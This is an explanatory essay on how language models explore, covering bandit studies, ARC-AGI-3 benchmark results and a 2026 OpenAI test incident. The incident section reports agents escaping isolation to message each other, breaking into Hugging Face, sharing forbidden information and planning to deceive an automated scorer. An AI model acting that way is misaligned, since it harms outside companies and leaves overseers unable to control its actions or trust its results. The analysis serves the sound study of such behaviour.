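A large language model first learns to predict text, and most developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers can use a bandit problem to test whether the model can explore without special training for the task. They describe the arms in words, report the result of each pull and ask the model to choose again.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on multi-armed bandit problems. In the main problem, one of five arms succeeded 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, and the models usually had 100 pulls. The researchers varied the prompt, for example by hinting that the model should explore, summarizing past results or asking it to reason step by step.

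The only combination that worked well was GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and step-by-step reasoning, which collected about as much reward as Thompson sampling. Without the summary, GPT-4 failed even though it could see every past result. With the most basic prompt, it played 20 games of 500 pulls each. In more than 60 per cent of them, it chose the best arm only a handful of times and then never again. Some other combinations failed because they chose all the arms about equally often instead of settling on the good ones.

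Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare the first kind of failure to a "greedy" method that tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the best average so far. In their problem, the best arm has a 40 per cent chance of failing on its first pull, and there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the other four succeeds on its first pull. Both happen about 35 per cent of the time. The greedy method then never returns to the best arm, because that arm's average stays at zero while any arm that has succeeded once has a higher one. A Bayes-optimal agent with 99 pulls left would not stop trying an arm after one failure.

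These three models are long out of date, but later studies have found related problems. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (March 2026) tested language models on a choice between two arms that either both succeeded 25 per cent of the time or succeeded 75 and 25 per cent of the time. It concludes that the models explored too little in both cases, learned slowly and stuck rigidly to their choices. Making their output more random mostly changed how the behaviour looked, not the underlying strategy. The case with equal arms is weak evidence of a harmful mistake, however, because switching could not have increased the expected reward. The models would have had a reason to switch only because they didn't know the arms were equal.

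Other results are more favourable. *TextBandit* (2025) describes a comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which language models tried more options early in a game than late, as the theory predicts, and behaved more like people when they reasoned step by step. According to a summary in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Nie and colleagues found in 2025 that models explored better with further training or with help from a standard algorithm. Arumugam and Griffiths found in the same year that having a language model carry out a form of Thompson sampling could work much better than leaving it to explore by itself. But the same summary reports that Park and colleagues still found systematic inefficiencies in 2026.

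A language model may do badly on a bandit problem even if it values information. *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that a language model has to express its choice in words, so its answer may be invalid or vary by chance, whereas a standard bandit algorithm picks an arm directly. The summary helped GPT-4, which suggests another problem, since a model that miscounts its past results can't tell which arms are worth trying again.

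#### Saying and doing

Models that reason before answering often write that they want to explore. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026) tested whether they then explore. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning. Another language model rated how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore, and the researchers compared these ratings with what the models tried next.

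The researchers measured exploration in three ways. Two of them, how rare a choice was and how much it differed from earlier ones, did not correlate with the stated intention. The third, how much the choice extended the range of options tried, correlated with it only weakly. The models stayed close to what they had already tried, and reasoning strengthened this tendency. When the researchers gave the models a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations became positive.

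The paper also says the models reliably act on their intentions to explore, so the result may depend on what counts as exploration. But a model can evidently know that exploring is a good idea and still not recognize which action would be informative, a problem the tool helped with. This also means that a model's written reasons are an uncertain guide to why it explores, which matters when investigators use them to reconstruct an incident.

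### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the aim and the options, which bandit problems give at the start. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. In its published prompt, the foundation tells AI models little more than that they are playing a game and should win it. A model therefore has to explore for the sake of another goal, as the convergence thesis describes.

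The score for each level compares the number of actions a model takes, a, with a human baseline, h. Up to a cap for unusually efficient play, it is

(h/a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and the test stops once it has used five times the baseline. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first and easiest level provides a fifteenth of the score, so a model that matched people on that level and then got stuck would score 6.7 per cent.

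When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model came close even to that, and the best score in the April revision of the paper was 0.50 per cent. At least two of ten human players had solved each game in full, which was the requirement for including it. The models' results had changed completely by September.

| Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at release | 0.50% |
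| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, high reasoning effort | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, no reasoning effort | 96.7% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes of its choice, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The fair comparison between models is therefore Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the press, including TNW's own earlier coverage, for comparing Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent.

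#### What a low score can mean

The difference in scores between harnesses shows that poor exploration was only part of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had previously got past the first. An agent gains little from running experiments if it forgets the results. GPT-4's need for a summary in the bandit problems also supports this.

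A simple program can also beat a language model at these games without judging what information is worth. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes one that keeps a map of every state it has reached and every action it has tried there. It works through the untried actions, starting with those that involve eye-catching parts of the screen. On an early version of the benchmark, it did significantly better than the leading language models of the time. The benchmark penalizes wasted actions heavily partly because thorough search can be enough to win.

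#### What a high score can mean

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so it can't have succeeded by trying everything. ARC Prize also reports that it summarized unfamiliar games as short lists of logical rules. This is strong evidence that a current language model can find out what it needs to know when its goal requires it. Claims that such models can't explore, based on GPT-4's bandit results, no longer hold for the best systems.

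The score is weaker evidence of how Astra decides when to explore. It counts all actions together, so a level finished in 20 moves may have involved fifteen experiments or two. The published prompt also doesn't mention that actions count against the player, so a model has little reason to save them if its only goal is to win. The benchmark doesn't show whether it would explore less if each experiment used up something it needed. Many of the games also have an undo button, which makes mistakes easy to reverse, so the results are little evidence of how cautious a model would be in a world with traps.

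We also can't tell from the score where the ability came from. The foundation warned that developers could train models on large numbers of similar games, which would resemble the meta-learning experiments on a larger scale. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with no reasoning effort, which suggests that it doesn't need to deliberate for long before each move. That is consistent with a skill acquired in training. But a learned skill can still serve a goal, just as the small bandit networks explored well without writing out any calculations.

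Finally, a model cannot win these games without exploring, so they test whether it can explore but not whether it would do so when the task doesn't require it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. The agents were meant to work alone in isolated environments, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

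Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

Many of the agents' tasks were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. The agents soon found another way to produce the required answers, but after reading a paper about the test, they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show how it worked.

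As far as METR could tell, there was no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. They had broken into another company partly to learn how to get past the check.

METR had an AI system analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
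|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The system labelled about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but both accounts describe agents looking for information that they thought would help them pass.

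#### Information for a goal

The theory of the value of information explains much of this behaviour, given what the agents believed. They didn't know how the scorer worked, and finding out could have changed what they submitted. Some of their reasoning resembles the textbook calculation. Just before submitting its work, one agent considered running an experiment on the scorer. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might have more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its submission, so it decided against it.

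METR found that other agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. Some volunteered to run experiments that could ruin their own chances and would benefit only other agents. An agent that cared only about its own result would have refused, though several of those who volunteered thought they had already failed.

Their behaviour makes more sense if they cared about the group. Suppose an agent with a 50 per cent chance of passing can give it up to learn something that raises the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group gains one pass for the half a pass the agent gives up. A single discovery can be used many times, so a group can have good reason to run experiments that would make no sense for any member alone.

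The biochemical study suggests that the agents' written reasoning can't settle the matter. The free-answer test would be more informative. If researchers truthfully told the agents how the scorer worked, agents looking only for that information would stop, but those also seeking login details or infrastructure might continue. METR couldn't run any experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

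#### A habit from training

The agents might also have probed their surroundings because training had repeatedly rewarded them for it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to post a message with a particular time on it, using a website that offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that it had far more access than anyone intended, used that access to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model. In the same run, agents increasingly passed one another information they weren't supposed to share.

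This is good evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, although OpenAI is reporting on its own systems, and METR's investigation didn't cover training. This evidence doesn't rule out the explanation in terms of goals. Probing earned reward because it found something useful, so training may have produced agents that look for useful information, agents that probe whenever they get stuck, or some mixture. The first two kinds of agent would behave differently where probing couldn't help, but the incident provides little evidence from such cases.

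OpenAI's later experiments show that the usefulness of information doesn't determine how far an agent will go to get it. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software that surround its public products. The tasks were just as hard, and information about the scorer would have been just as useful. Instructions to stay within bounds evidently gave the agents a reason, or triggered a habit, that usually kept them from breaking in.

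Without those instructions, ethical concerns rarely had much effect. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but most joined in anyway. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, these agents were not indifferent to other people's interests, but their concern did not reliably restrain them.

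#### A search for reward

OpenAI calls the agents' behavior *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The term doesn't specify what the agent wants. An agent would have reason to study a scorer that blocked it whether it wanted to complete its task, get a high score, or get the reward itself.

The incident resembles Cohen's thought experiment with the camera. The agents considered different theories of what determined their score, ran experiments to find out, and planned to deceive the scorer once they understood it. This makes Cohen's step from uncertainty about a score to experiments on its source look much more realistic than older examples of reward tampering did. It doesn't support his further claim that agents would secure their reward permanently. The agents were trying to pass particular tests, and some gave up their own chance of a good score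 to help others, which is hard to explain if each wanted only its own reward.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the target they are allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. If this result holds up, a model that is far better at exploring unfamiliar games can also be far less likely to explore where it shouldn't. But OpenAI was testing its own new product against an incident it already knew about, and Astra may behave differently in other situations.
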